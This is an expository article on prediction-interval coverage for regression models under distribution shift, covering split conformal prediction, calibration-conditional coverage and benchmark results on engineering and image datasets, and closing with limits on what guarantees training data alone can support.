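# Coverage Guarantees for Learned Regression Models Outside Their Training Distribution

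## What does a 95% prediction interval promise?

A regression model estimates a number, such as the strength of a beam or the remaining life of an engine, from measured inputs. Learned regression models, such as neural networks, ensembles of decision trees and Gaussian processes, infer the relation between inputs and outcome from past examples. Every estimate has some error, so many come with a prediction interval, which gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a probability, commonly 95%, that the true value lies between them. Engineers use these intervals to set safety margins and to decide when a prediction is too uncertain to act on.

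The 95% probability holds only under assumptions about the data. The main one is that the model will be used on cases like those in its training data, which is often untrue in engineering. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, give the example of an engineer who approves a concrete mix on its predicted long-term strength when the laboratory has tested only young specimens. How far the engineer can trust the stated 95% depends on the assumption behind it and on whether the engineer can check that assumption.

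Statisticians call the stated probability the nominal coverage and write it 1 − α, so a 95% interval has α = 0.05. Empirical coverage is the share of observed outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If a laboratory crushes 200 specimens and 184 of the measured strengths lie inside their intervals, the empirical coverage is 92%. The source distribution is the one that produced the training data, and the target distribution is the one that produces the cases the model is used on.

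Concrete is a convenient running example because it gains strength as it cures, so a specimen's age matters a good deal. The public dataset that Lawal and colleagues use has 1,030 specimens, with compressive strength in megapascals (MPa) as the outcome and curing age as one of eight inputs.

### Outcomes and functions

Two specimens with the same recipe and the same age do not break at the same load. We can write the measured strength as Y = f(X) + noise, where X is the recipe and age, and f(X) is the average strength of all specimens with that recipe and age. A prediction interval is a claim about Y, the strength measured in the next test. A bound on the error of the function instead limits how far the model's estimate of f(x) can be from f(x), often at every x in some region at once.

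With enough specimens the error in f can shrink towards zero, but an interval for Y cannot become narrower than the noise allows. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 MPa, a 95% interval for Y is about ±5.9 MPa even if f is known exactly. In Gaussian process regression, which uses a probability distribution over possible functions, the predictive variance includes both uncertainty about f and observation noise. An engineer who drops the noise term gets an interval for f, which will be too narrow for the next specimen.

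Moving between claims about f and claims about Y takes extra assumptions. A bound on f, together with a known noise distribution, gives an interval for Y. Going from Y to f is harder, because intervals can contain 95% of all measured strengths while f lies outside them for some recipes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that statisticians estimating the mean of Y given X commonly assume that the distribution is smooth in some sense. Intervals for Y don't require that assumption.

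### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues trace to work by Papadopoulos and others in 2002, is the method with the weakest assumptions. It turns any model's predictions into intervals using a calibration set of labelled data not used in training and a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a prediction fits an outcome. With the absolute residual as the score, the procedure runs as follows.

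1. Split the labelled data at random into a training part and a calibration set of n points, and fit the model on the training part alone.
2. For each calibration point, compute the absolute residual, |measured value − predicted value|.
3. Sort the n residuals from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, report the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

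Suppose nine calibration specimens have residuals of 0.6, 1.1, 1.9, 2.4, 3.0, 3.8, 4.5, 5.7 and 9.2 MPa, and the engineer wants 80% coverage. Then k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and q is the eighth residual, 5.7 MPa. For a new specimen with a predicted strength of 42 MPa, the interval runs from 36.3 to 47.7 MPa. For 90% coverage, k is 9 and q is 9.2 MPa, so the interval runs from 32.8 to 51.2 MPa.

At 95% the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine residuals. Nine are too few to guarantee 95% coverage with a finite interval, so the method correctly returns an infinite one, though this is unhelpful. A finite interval requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or equivalently n ≥ (1 − α)/α. That means at least 19 calibration points for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. With only 19 points at 95%, q is the largest residual, so a single badly measured specimen can determine the width of every interval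 the engineer issues.

### The rank argument

The proof requires the n calibration points and the new point, taken together, to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool of specimens, although these are not independent.

The calibration data played no part in training, so after training the residual is a fixed function of a specimen's inputs and measured strength. Applying the same function to exchangeable specimens gives exchangeable residuals. The last of these n + 1 residuals belongs to the new specimen, whose strength has not yet been measured.

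If all n + 1 residuals are sorted from smallest to largest and there are no ties, the new specimen's residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The interval contains the new outcome exactly when the new residual is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration residual, which happens exactly when its rank is k or less. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how step 3 chose k. In the example with nine specimens, it is 8/10, exactly the 80% the engineer asked for.

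Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the probability, so without ties the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With ties, the coverage can exceed the upper limit, but the lower limit still holds.

The argument makes no assumption about the shape of the noise, the size of the sample or the quality of the model. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) present this as the method's main attraction for regression, because coverage holds in finite samples even when the assumptions behind the model fail. A poor model has large residuals, which make its intervals wide enough to keep the promised coverage.

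Separating training from calibration matters because a model fits its training data too closely. The residual of a new specimen therefore tends to be larger than the training residuals, and a quantile of the training residuals would be too small. The guarantee can also be lost more subtly. If an engineer compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller error and then computes q from the same set, the calibration data have influenced the score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that 1 − α is no longer assured. A reviewer can rule out both mistakes from a record of how the data were used, but cannot confirm exchangeability with the new specimen that way, because it concerns specimens that do not exist yet.

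With absolute residuals, every interval has the same width, 2q, however noisy the outcome is at a given input. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts from a model that learns a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome at each input. The score is how far the outcome lies outside that band, and is negative if the outcome lies inside. Both limits are then shifted outwards by q, or inwards if q is negative. The same rank argument applies. In the paper's simulation with uneven noise and a 90% target, the average interval length was 1.99, compared with 2.91 for absolute residuals, and empirical coverage was near 91% for both.

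### An average over inputs

The probability in the proof is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new specimen. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. It is weaker than many users suppose, partly because it allows coverage to vary widely across inputs.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an extreme example in which the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A, which is 90% of the population, and never for group B, the other 10%. Marginal coverage is 90%, as stated, but the sets are useless for group B. A concrete plant whose output is 95% ordinary mix and 5% high-strength mix could have the same problem with 95% intervals. Intervals built from absolute residuals can easily have a milder version of it, because they all share one width, which tends to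 be too large where predictions are easy and too small where they are hard.

The engineer can partly fix this if she cares about a few groups that she can name in advance. She can calibrate each group separately, which requires at least 19 calibration points per group for a finite 95% interval. She cannot guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions, as *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) recounts.

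### An average over calibration sets

An engineer normally calibrates once and then uses the same q for months or years. The proof averages over all the calibration sets she might have drawn, but her intervals depend on the one she did draw. Once q is fixed, the probability that the next interval contains its outcome, called calibration-conditional coverage, may be above or below 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the distribution of this coverage over calibration sets has a simple form when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result.

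The derivation is short. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the score, and suppose that it is continuous, so that there are no ties. Given q, the chance that the next residual is no larger than q is F(q). Applying F to each calibration residual turns the residuals into n independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the k-th smallest of them. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. If l is the integer part of (n + 1)α, then n + 1 − k = l, and so

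coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l).

Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vladimir Vovk. The model, the material and the noise have all dropped out, and only n and α remain. The mean is 1 − l/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and this recovers the marginal guarantee. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) observes, the marginal guarantee controls only that mean, while the lower tail determines how often an unlucky calibration set turns up. The variance is l(n + 1 − l)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). For α = 0.05 the distribution gives these values:

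| Calibration points | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 95% | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 38% | 14% |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 44% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 48% | negligible |

The middle column gets worse as the calibration set grows because the distribution tightens around 95% and becomes more symmetric, so nearly half of it lies just below the nominal level. Pournaderi (2026) states in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, with continuous scores and a large calibration set, the deployed intervals cover too little for about half of all calibration samples. The shortfall is usually well under two percentage points with 1,000 calibration points, but it can be serious with 19.

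An engineer who wants more than a guarantee about average coverage can get it by choosing a later position in the sorted list of residuals, which widens the intervals. With 100 calibration points, the standard rule uses the 96th smallest residual, and the chance that true coverage is below 95% is 44%. Using the 99th cuts that chance to about 4%. This stronger guarantee also requires a larger minimum sample. If q is the largest of n residuals, coverage falls below 95% with probability 0.95 to the power n, so it takes 59 points to bring that probability under 5%, while the average guarantee needs only 19.

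A test adds further noise because it observes only finitely many outcomes. Empirical coverage then follows a mixture of a binomial and a Beta distribution, which *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives. With 1,000 calibration points and 200 test specimens, the standard deviation of empirical coverage is about 1.7 percentage points. The 184 hits out of 200 mentioned earlier would be low for a 95% interval but would hardly prove that anything was wrong. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) treats the binomial part as negligible only for test sets of a million points or more, far more specimens than most laboratories can test.

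### Three ways for the proof to fail

This fluctuation occurs even when the assumptions hold. A more serious problem arises when the new specimens come from a different distribution. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes combines the distribution of the inputs with the distribution of the outcome given the input, and a change in either one breaks exchangeability. The proof then fails at its first step, so it no longer shows that the rank is uniform. How much of the guarantee can be recovered depends on which of the two distributions changed.

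To see this, simplify the concrete example and suppose that the calibration set contains only 7-day and 28-day specimens, in equal numbers. Suppose also that the residual exceeds q for 2% of the 7-day specimens and for 8% of the 28-day ones. Overall 5% of outcomes miss their intervals, and coverage is 95%. (These rates are again invented.)

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation of outcome to input stays the same. Suppose the plant begins to request 90% of its predictions at 28 days. The miss rate becomes 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.4%, and coverage drops to 92.6%. In terms of the proof, the new residual is no longer equally likely to take any rank, because it now comes mostly from the group with large errors and so tends to rank near the top. The rates of 2% and 8% still hold within their groups, so the calibration set contains the information the engineer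 needs, but in the wrong proportions. Lawal and colleagues construct this kind of shift by assigning each specimen to the source data with a probability that falls with age. Source and target then both span the full range of ages, but older specimens are more common in the target.

Conditional shift is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, whether or not the inputs themselves change. Suppose the cement supplier alters its product and none of the eight inputs records the change. The recipes and ages look the same as before, but the strengths differ, and the rates of 2% and 8% are now wrong by an unknown amount. Even among specimens with identical inputs, the old residuals are no longer a fair sample of the new ones, so correcting the proportions of young and old specimens does not make the argument valid again.

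The benchmark of Lawal and colleagues includes two cases where the main change is of this type. In one, turbofan engines develop a fault that was absent from the training data. In the other, a low-cost air-quality sensor calibrated up to the end of November is used through the winter. Checking any single input against its earlier range would have flagged at most 1.6% of the winter readings, even though cold weather and the ageing of the sensor had changed how its signal relates to the carbon monoxide in the air.

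Extrapolation is prediction at inputs where the source distribution has no data. In the concrete dataset, Lawal and colleagues train on specimens up to 28 days old and predict the strength of the 281 older ones. In the simplified example, this adds a third miss rate for 90-day specimens, and the calibration specimens provide no information about it. The rank argument fails even if the chemistry of curing, and so the relation between strength and age, is unchanged. Reweighting the calibration residuals does not help, because none of them come from 90-day specimens.

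Coverage beyond day 28 then depends on how the model extrapolates. An ensemble of decision trees predicts a constant value past its last split. If the concrete keeps gaining strength, the residuals grow with age while q stays at the value calibrated on young specimens, so coverage can fall far below the nominal level. A Gaussian process with a standard (stationary) kernel returns to its prior mean and widens its intervals as it moves away from the data. How fast they widen depends on the kernel, which was chosen without strength data from old concrete.

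The three also differ in how early the engineer can detect them. Recorded ages are enough to reveal a new mix of young and old specimens, or a request for a prediction at 90 days, before anyone breaks a specimen. A conditional shift can leave every recorded input unchanged, so with the altered cement the first sign would be the crushing tests, which for 28-day strength come four weeks after the pour.

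## How much coverage is lost under distribution shift?

Intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% can lose anywhere from none to all of that coverage, and the loss depends more on the dataset than on the method that produced the intervals. The fullest measurements for engineering data come from the preprint by Lawal and colleagues, who tested 12 methods on seven public datasets at three levels of shift, always with a nominal coverage of 95%. Most earlier comparisons of regression intervals split their data at random, which makes the test points exchangeable with the calibration points. Those comparisons therefore could not show what happens when exchangeability fails.

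### Seven datasets and three levels of shift

At the level without shift, Lawal and colleagues train on part of the source data and test on the rest. Under soft shift the source and target data overlap, but the target contains more of one kind of case, such as old concrete. Under hard shift the target contains only cases that the source data leave out:

| Dataset | Outcome | Source data | Target data under hard shift |
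|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Specimens up to 28 days old | Older specimens |
| Energy | Heating load of simulated buildings | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (speed relative to hull length) up to 0.35 | Froude number above 0.35 |
| Naval | Decay of a gas-turbine compressor | Ship speeds up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
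| Turbofan | Remaining life of simulated engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide concentration | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

The turbofan and air-quality datasets undergo a conditional shift, and the other five require extrapolation.

The 12 methods include a Gaussian process and three kinds of neural network that estimate uncertainty by using several sets of weights. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for every weight and combines 100 networks drawn from it. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and makes 100 predictions, switching off a different random set of units each time. A deep ensemble trains five networks from different random starting points. In all three, each prediction consists of a mean and a variance, and the interval combines the predicted noise with the disagreement between predictions.

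Three methods use decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions called leaves and predict from the training outcomes in each leaf. NGBoost adds up the predictions of many small trees to estimate the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. A quantile regression forest grows 300 trees and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the training outcomes in the same leaves as the new input. The LightGBM quantile model trains a separate set of trees for each quantile and sums their predictions. A quantile regression network predicts the quantiles with a neural network.

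The remaining four methods are conformal. Split conformal prediction and conformalized quantile regression both use LightGBM trees. The conformal Gaussian process divides each residual by the Gaussian process's standard deviation before taking the quantile, so its intervals are wider where that deviation is large. Weighted conformalized quantile regression reweights the calibration set to resemble the target data and can abstain, which it did on an average of 85% of hard-shift points. The results below are therefore for the 11 methods that always return a finite interval.

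Lawal and colleagues chose every setting from source data alone, as an engineer would have to before deployment. They repeated each experiment five times with different random splits and weighted each dataset equally in the averages.

### Coverage at each level

The last column of this table gives the average interval width under hard shift as a share of the range of outcomes in the dataset.

| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Soft shift, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
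|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile regression forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| LightGBM quantile model | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Quantile regression network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
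| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |

Without shift, the conformal methods had the coverage that theory guarantees, and none covered less than 94.6% on any dataset. The Bayesian network, dropout and the ensemble came close to this coverage without a guarantee. The LightGBM quantile model covered only 81% on average and 68% on the small yacht dataset even without shift, so its low coverage under hard shift is only partly due to the shift.

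Under soft shift, most methods lost a few points of coverage on average. The losses were larger in the worst subgroup, which for the concrete data is the worst of four age bands. Every method in the table except the conformal Gaussian process covered its worst subgroup 5 to 10 points less often than the target data as a whole. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to lie below their average. With four groups of 100 specimens and a true coverage of 90% in each, the lowest observed figure would be about three points below 90%, so a gap of ten points is harder to explain by chance. For the concrete, yacht and naval data, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable, and Lawal and colleagues found the worst coverage in the band furthest from the source data.

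Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75%. Nine of the 11 methods lost 32 to 48 percentage points, and these losses were consistent across repeated runs. The Gaussian process and its conformal version lost less on average (23 and 21 points), but their results varied widely. The conformal version covered every old concrete specimen but only 32% of the yacht tests.

Averaged over the 11 methods, coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two with a conditional shift. Neither average is a useful forecast for a particular application, because coverage for individual combinations of method and dataset ranged from 0% to 100% under extrapolation and from 53% to 99% under conditional shift.

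Lawal and colleagues also compared the methods by the Winkler score, but found no ranking that an engineer could rely on under hard shift. The score is the width of the interval plus, for each miss at the 95% level, 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, so it penalizes both unnecessarily wide intervals and overconfidence. No method had the best score on more than two datasets under hard shift, and a statistical test found no systematic difference between the methods' ranks (p = 0.63). With only seven datasets, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

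### Growth in prediction error

An interval centred on the prediction misses the true value when the error exceeds half the interval's width, so coverage falls when errors grow faster than intervals widen. Lawal and colleagues measured error growth as the ratio of root-mean-square error under hard shift to that without shift. The median method's error grew 1.4-fold on the power plant and the turbofan engines, 2-fold on air quality, 3.6-fold on concrete, 5.6-fold on energy, 14-fold on naval data and 70-fold on yachts. The rank correlation between error growth and coverage loss was 0.74 across all 77 combinations of method and dataset. These combinations share seven datasets, so they provide much less information than 77 independent observations.

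A simple calculation shows how steep the relation can be. Suppose that errors are Gaussian with mean zero, that the interval has exactly 95% coverage on source data, and that its width never changes. If the standard deviation of the errors grows by a factor r, coverage becomes

2Φ(1.96/r) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For r = 1.4 this gives 84%, for r = 2 it gives 67%, and for r = 3.6 it gives 41%. At r = 14 only 11% of outcomes remain inside.

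With the measured growth factors, the formula gives an average coverage of about 33% for the five extrapolation datasets and 76% for the two conditional shifts. The measured averages are somewhat higher, at 46% and 81%, as one would expect if some methods widened their intervals. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that coverage in this benchmark was lower under extrapolation than under conditional shift mostly because errors grew more. Conditional shift can also be severe, since a supplier's change to the cement could alter strengths by any amount. The two examples here happened to raise errors by a factor of two or less.

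Methods with low error on the target data can still have poor coverage. Split conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile forest had the smallest errors under hard shift, at 18% to 19% of the outcome range, but their intervals covered only 40% to 55% of outcomes. The intervals barely widened as the errors grew.

### Tree models beyond their data

The energy dataset shows this failure most clearly. Buildings with more glazing need more heating, and the target buildings have 40% glazing, more than any building in the source data. Every tree sends such a building to the same leaf as an otherwise identical building with 25% glazing, because no split lies above 25%. In one run, the quantile forest and conformalized quantile regression both predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4 kWh/m².

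The interval comes from the same leaves, so it doesn't move either. Coverage was 2% for the quantile forest, the LightGBM quantile model and NGBoost, 3% for split conformal prediction and 4% for conformalized quantile regression. On the yacht data, where resistance climbs steeply with speed, all the tree-based methods had 0% coverage.

Conformal calibration cannot correct this loss of coverage. It widens the interval by an amount learned from source residuals, which was small because the model was accurate at 25% glazing. The problem follows from the model's structure, so an engineer can anticipate it without test data from the target if she notices that an input lies outside its training range and that the outcome depends on that input.

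### Gaussian processes and the cost of width

A Gaussian process does widen its intervals away from the data. Its predictive variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x) + σ².

Here k is the kernel, a function that sets how strongly the outcomes at two inputs are assumed to be related. The vector k(x) holds the kernel values between x and the training inputs, K holds those among the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The middle term is how much the training data reduce the variance. With a stationary kernel, k(x) shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the data, so the reduction disappears and the variance rises to k(x, x) + σ², its value without training data.

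This explains why the two Gaussian-process methods had the highest coverage under hard shift and the widest intervals, at 56% and 67% of the outcome range. Intervals can become too wide to be useful. With the common radial basis function kernel, the Gaussian process covered every naval target point, but its intervals were on average twice as wide as the entire range of outcomes.

Source data provide little information about how fast the kernel should decay in regions they do not reach. Lawal and colleagues compared the radial basis function kernel with kernels selected on source data, mostly from the rougher Matérn family. The selected kernels reduced the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 100% to 54% on the naval data but raised it from 25% to 72% on the energy data. The same selection rule produced both changes, and an engineer could not have known in advance whether it would raise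 or lower coverage.

Distance from the training data is a poor way to detect a conditional shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outputs changes. The Gaussian-process methods, which widen their intervals as inputs move away from the training data, covered only 71% to 72% of the air-quality target data, the lowest coverage of the 11 methods. The winter inputs stayed close to earlier ones, so distance added little to the interval widths.

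### Neural networks that disagree too little

A deep ensemble gets its extra width from disagreement. If network i of M predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of the means, the ensemble's variance is

(1/M) Σ [(μᵢ − μ̄)² + σᵢ²].

The second term is the predicted noise, which the networks learned only from source data. The first term grows if the networks extend the trend differently. The networks in the benchmark are piecewise linear, so each one continues along some straight line beyond the data. But they share an architecture and a training set, and if they all continue along similar lines, their predictions will be close even where all of them are wrong.

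The measurements fit this account. Under hard shift, the rank correlation between the ensemble's interval width and its actual error had a median of 0.65 over the datasets, so its intervals tended to be wider where its predictions were worse. Its coverage was still only 60%. On average, the half-width of its intervals was about 20% of the outcome range, while its root-mean-square error was 36%. Tree-based quantile methods had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.23. Split conformal prediction gives every interval the same width, so its widths cannot rank predictions by error.

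Widening every ensemble interval by the same suitable factor would restore average coverage and keep the useful ordering of their widths. Finding that factor requires outcomes from the target distribution, and Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor fitted to source data would work.

Dropout and the Bayesian network estimate disagreement by sampling weights around a single trained solution. Under hard shift, dropout covered 65% of outcomes with narrower intervals than the ensemble's, partly because its predictions were more accurate. The Bayesian network covered 54%. The quantile regression network learns only the spread of outcomes around its prediction, so it has no term for disagreement. It had the largest errors of all the methods and covered 46%.

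### One winter of sensor readings

The air-quality data are the benchmark's only field measurements tracked over time. A low-cost sensor stood beside a certified instrument on an Italian city road from March 2004 to April 2005. Lawal and colleagues scored each month separately from December 2004 onwards, covering all 2,573 hours.

On held-out hours from before December, the methods' intervals covered 93% to 97% of observed values. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered between 69% and 74% each month, the deep ensemble between 77% and 84%, and conformalized quantile regression between 86% and 93%. Coverage fell in the first weeks of winter and stayed low, so an engineer would have had little time to notice the trend and recalibrate.

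These monthly figures come from a single run, although they agree with the five-run averages. They also cover the mildest of the benchmark's hard shifts.

### How much weight the benchmark can bear

The preprint is still a draft in some respects. Its reference list contains notes to verify page numbers, and outsiders cannot yet rerun the experiments because the authors plan to release the code on publication. Its main limitation is that it uses only seven datasets. Each contributes a seventh of every average, so covering nothing on one dataset lowers a method's average by more than 13 points. The repeated runs show that a loss is consistent on these datasets, but not how common it is elsewhere.

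Each dataset has one shift variable and one threshold, so concrete at 35 days and concrete at a year both count as hard shift, and the average does not show how quickly coverage declines between them. Three datasets come from simulators and the yacht data from towing-tank tests. Training sets had at most 3,000 rows, and the benchmark covers only 95% intervals for a single outcome. The exact averages would probably change with a different selection of datasets. The mechanisms behind the coverage loss are better supported, because they follow from how the models work and the numbers only illustrate them.

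### Earlier evidence from images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, had already found large losses in a different setting. They trained neural networks to estimate a number from a small image, using 6,592 to 20,614 training images per dataset. They compared split conformal prediction, quantile regression, a network that outputs a Gaussian mean and variance, and ensembles of plain and of Gaussian networks. They adjusted every method's intervals on held-out source data until coverage there matched the nominal 90%.

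Two synthetic datasets had controlled shifts. One task is to count the cells in an artificial microscope image. When source and target images both contained 1 to 200 cells, all five methods had 90% to 91% coverage. When the source images contained only about 50 to 150 cells and the target images 1 to 200, coverage fell to between 50% and 59%. Versions with smaller shifts also lost coverage, but less.

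Coverage outside the source range was much lower than those averages. If the counts are spread evenly, half the target images lie inside the source range. At 90% coverage, they contribute 45 percentage points to the average, so coverage on the other half was only about 10% to 27%. Gustafsson and colleagues also removed the middle of the range from the source data instead of the ends. Overall coverage was then 64% to 71%, which by the same arithmetic means about 38% to 51% inside the gap. The intervals were unreliable in both cases, but less so when interpolating than when extrapolating.

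On six real datasets none of the five methods reached 90%:

| Quantity estimated | Difference between source and target | Coverage of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour area in brain scans | Different scans, split at random | 87–89% |
| Wealth index from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–87% |
| Area of skin lesions | Austria, then Australia | 71–82% |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | Contracted hearts, then filled ones | 60–80% |
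| Building area in aerial images | Two American cities, then rural Austria | 64–81% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue images | Different hospitals and staining | 55–84% |

Gustafsson and colleagues also tried abstention, fitting a probability density to the network's internal features on the training images and withholding the prediction when a new image's features had low density. For the synthetic cell counts, this withheld 46% of the predictions and raised the Gaussian network's coverage from 54% to 89%. For heart volumes, it withheld 29% and raised coverage only from 73% to 75%. They could not explain the difference, but it suggests that results on synthetic data may not show how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs will work on real data.

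In the newer benchmark, which uses tabular engineering data, intervals that are accurate without shift also lose coverage under it, whether or not they began with a conformal guarantee. Gustafsson and colleagues also found that coverage was generally worse where prediction error had grown more, with the tissue images as the clear exception.

Lawal and colleagues also test tree models and Gaussian processes, and they separate extrapolation from conditional shift. They measure interval widths on the target data. The image study reports widths only for source data, so it cannot show how far the intervals widened. Lawal and colleagues' results weaken the case for ensembles, which had the best average coverage on the real image datasets but did not stand out on engineering data.

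The image study bears on the question Lawal and colleagues left open about rescaling ensembles. After calibration on source data, the Gaussian ensemble still covered only 55% of the tissue images and 80% of the heart volumes. The calibration added a constant to each interval limit instead of multiplying the width, so the study did not directly test rescaling. Still, the result suggests that a simple correction based on source data is unlikely to work in general.

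### Cases where the intervals held

New equipment does not always reduce coverage. Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, trained neural networks on operating data from 122 real engines and tested them on six others. Four of their five methods achieved 94% to 98% coverage against a target of 95%: Monte Carlo dropout, a network with a constant error variance, a network that predicts the variance, and a network that outputs the two interval limits directly. They introduced no deliberate shift, so the results are only weak evidence about coverage under unfamiliar conditions.

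The fifth method, an ensemble of ten networks, had only 35% coverage, although its average error of 6.1 °C was the smallest. Its intervals were 6.8 °C wide on average, or 3.4 °C on either side of the prediction. The written procedure adds a noise variance to the disagreement between networks, but the constant-variance method, which uses only that noise term, produced intervals 32 °C wide. The reported ensemble intervals therefore seem to omit the noise term. They would then be intervals for the regression function rather than for the next temperature reading, which would explain the low coverage even without a distribution shift.

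The successes also call for some caution, because the paper's tables conflict. The constant-variance method covers 99% to 100% in each of takeoff, climb and cruise but only 94% overall, although any weighted average of the three phases would be between 99% and 100%. Likewise, the dropout intervals are wider on average over the whole test than in any single phase.

Coverage also held up in a harder test, on the turbofan data of Lawal and colleagues. The test engines had a fan fault that the source engines never had, yet split conformal prediction covered 94% of outcomes and the conformal Gaussian process covered 99%. Errors had grown only 1.4-fold, and the intervals were already wide. In the tests without shift, the split conformal intervals spanned about 66% of the outcome range, which is more than 80 operating cycles because the dataset caps remaining life at 125. Intervals that wide can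 still cover the outcome when errors grow moderately, but they give a maintenance planner little help in deciding when to remove an engine.

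## What can no method guarantee from training data alone?

The turbofan intervals kept their coverage because prediction errors happened to grow only moderately, which the engineer could not have learned from the source data. A guarantee must hold in every situation that its assumptions allow, so it cannot depend on such luck. Without an assumption that links the target to the source, the only intervals that meet this standard are too wide to be useful. The proofs of this result also show which assumptions would be enough.

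### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the engineer has tested specimens up to 28 days old and wants an interval for one recipe at 90 days. The concrete might keep hardening and reach 55 MPa, or a slow reaction might begin after day 28 and reduce its strength to 25 MPa. The strengths measured by day 28 have the same distribution in both cases, so any method will report the same intervals with the same probabilities. An interval from 50 to 60 MPa would contain the 90-day strength only if the concrete kept hardening.

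A short calculation shows how wide a guaranteed interval has to be. Let C be the interval that a method reports at 90 days, which is random because the training sample is random. For any strength y, there is a possible world in which the 90-day strength is y. A method that guarantees coverage of 1 − α must include y in C with probability at least 1 − α in that world. But C has the same distribution in all these worlds, so in each of them it must contain every possible y with probability at least 1 − α. Integrating over y gives

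expected length of C = ∫ P(y ∈ C) dy ≥ (1 − α) × (length of the range of possible outcomes).

Suppose a method uses only training data and guarantees 95% coverage however outcomes change outside the training distribution. If the outcome can be any real number, the method's intervals must have infinite expected length. If the outcome is a concrete strength between 0 and 100 MPa, the intervals must be at least 95 MPa long on average. An absurd rule achieves exactly this minimum by reporting the whole range 95% of the time and an empty interval otherwise. The intervals must be this long on average even if the new concrete hardens normally, because the training data can't show whether it will.

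Assuming that strength is a smooth function of age doesn't limit what strength can be after day 28, because two infinitely differentiable curves can coincide up to that day and then separate by any amount. A numerical bound on how fast strength can change does limit it, but the engineer would have to justify the number from chemistry, since tests on young specimens can't show that it holds for older ones.

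Finite intervals can still cover outcomes outside the training distribution. Some did so for the old concrete in the benchmark of Lawal and colleagues, but the source data alone could not have guaranteed that coverage.

### Unlabelled target inputs

Engineers often have many target inputs long before they have any outcomes. For example, a concrete plant records the recipe of every batch on the day the batch is poured. Engineers can use these records to tell when a request lies outside the range of the source data, but not to detect a conditional shift.

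In the earlier cement example, the supplier may have altered the cement without any recorded input changing. The source data and target inputs are the same whether or not this happened. Any check that uses only inputs therefore has the same probability of raising an alarm in both cases, whether it compares averages, measures distance from the training data or trains a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones. If the check raises a false alarm in 1% of months with the old cement, it will also raise an alarm in 1% of months with the altered cement, no matter how many inputs are collected.

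A conditional shift may come with a change in the inputs, as when winter brought colder air and the gas sensor had also aged. An input check might then raise an alarm, but it would raise the same alarm if the air were colder and the sensor still worked perfectly. The engineer therefore cannot tell from the alarm whether the old relation still holds.

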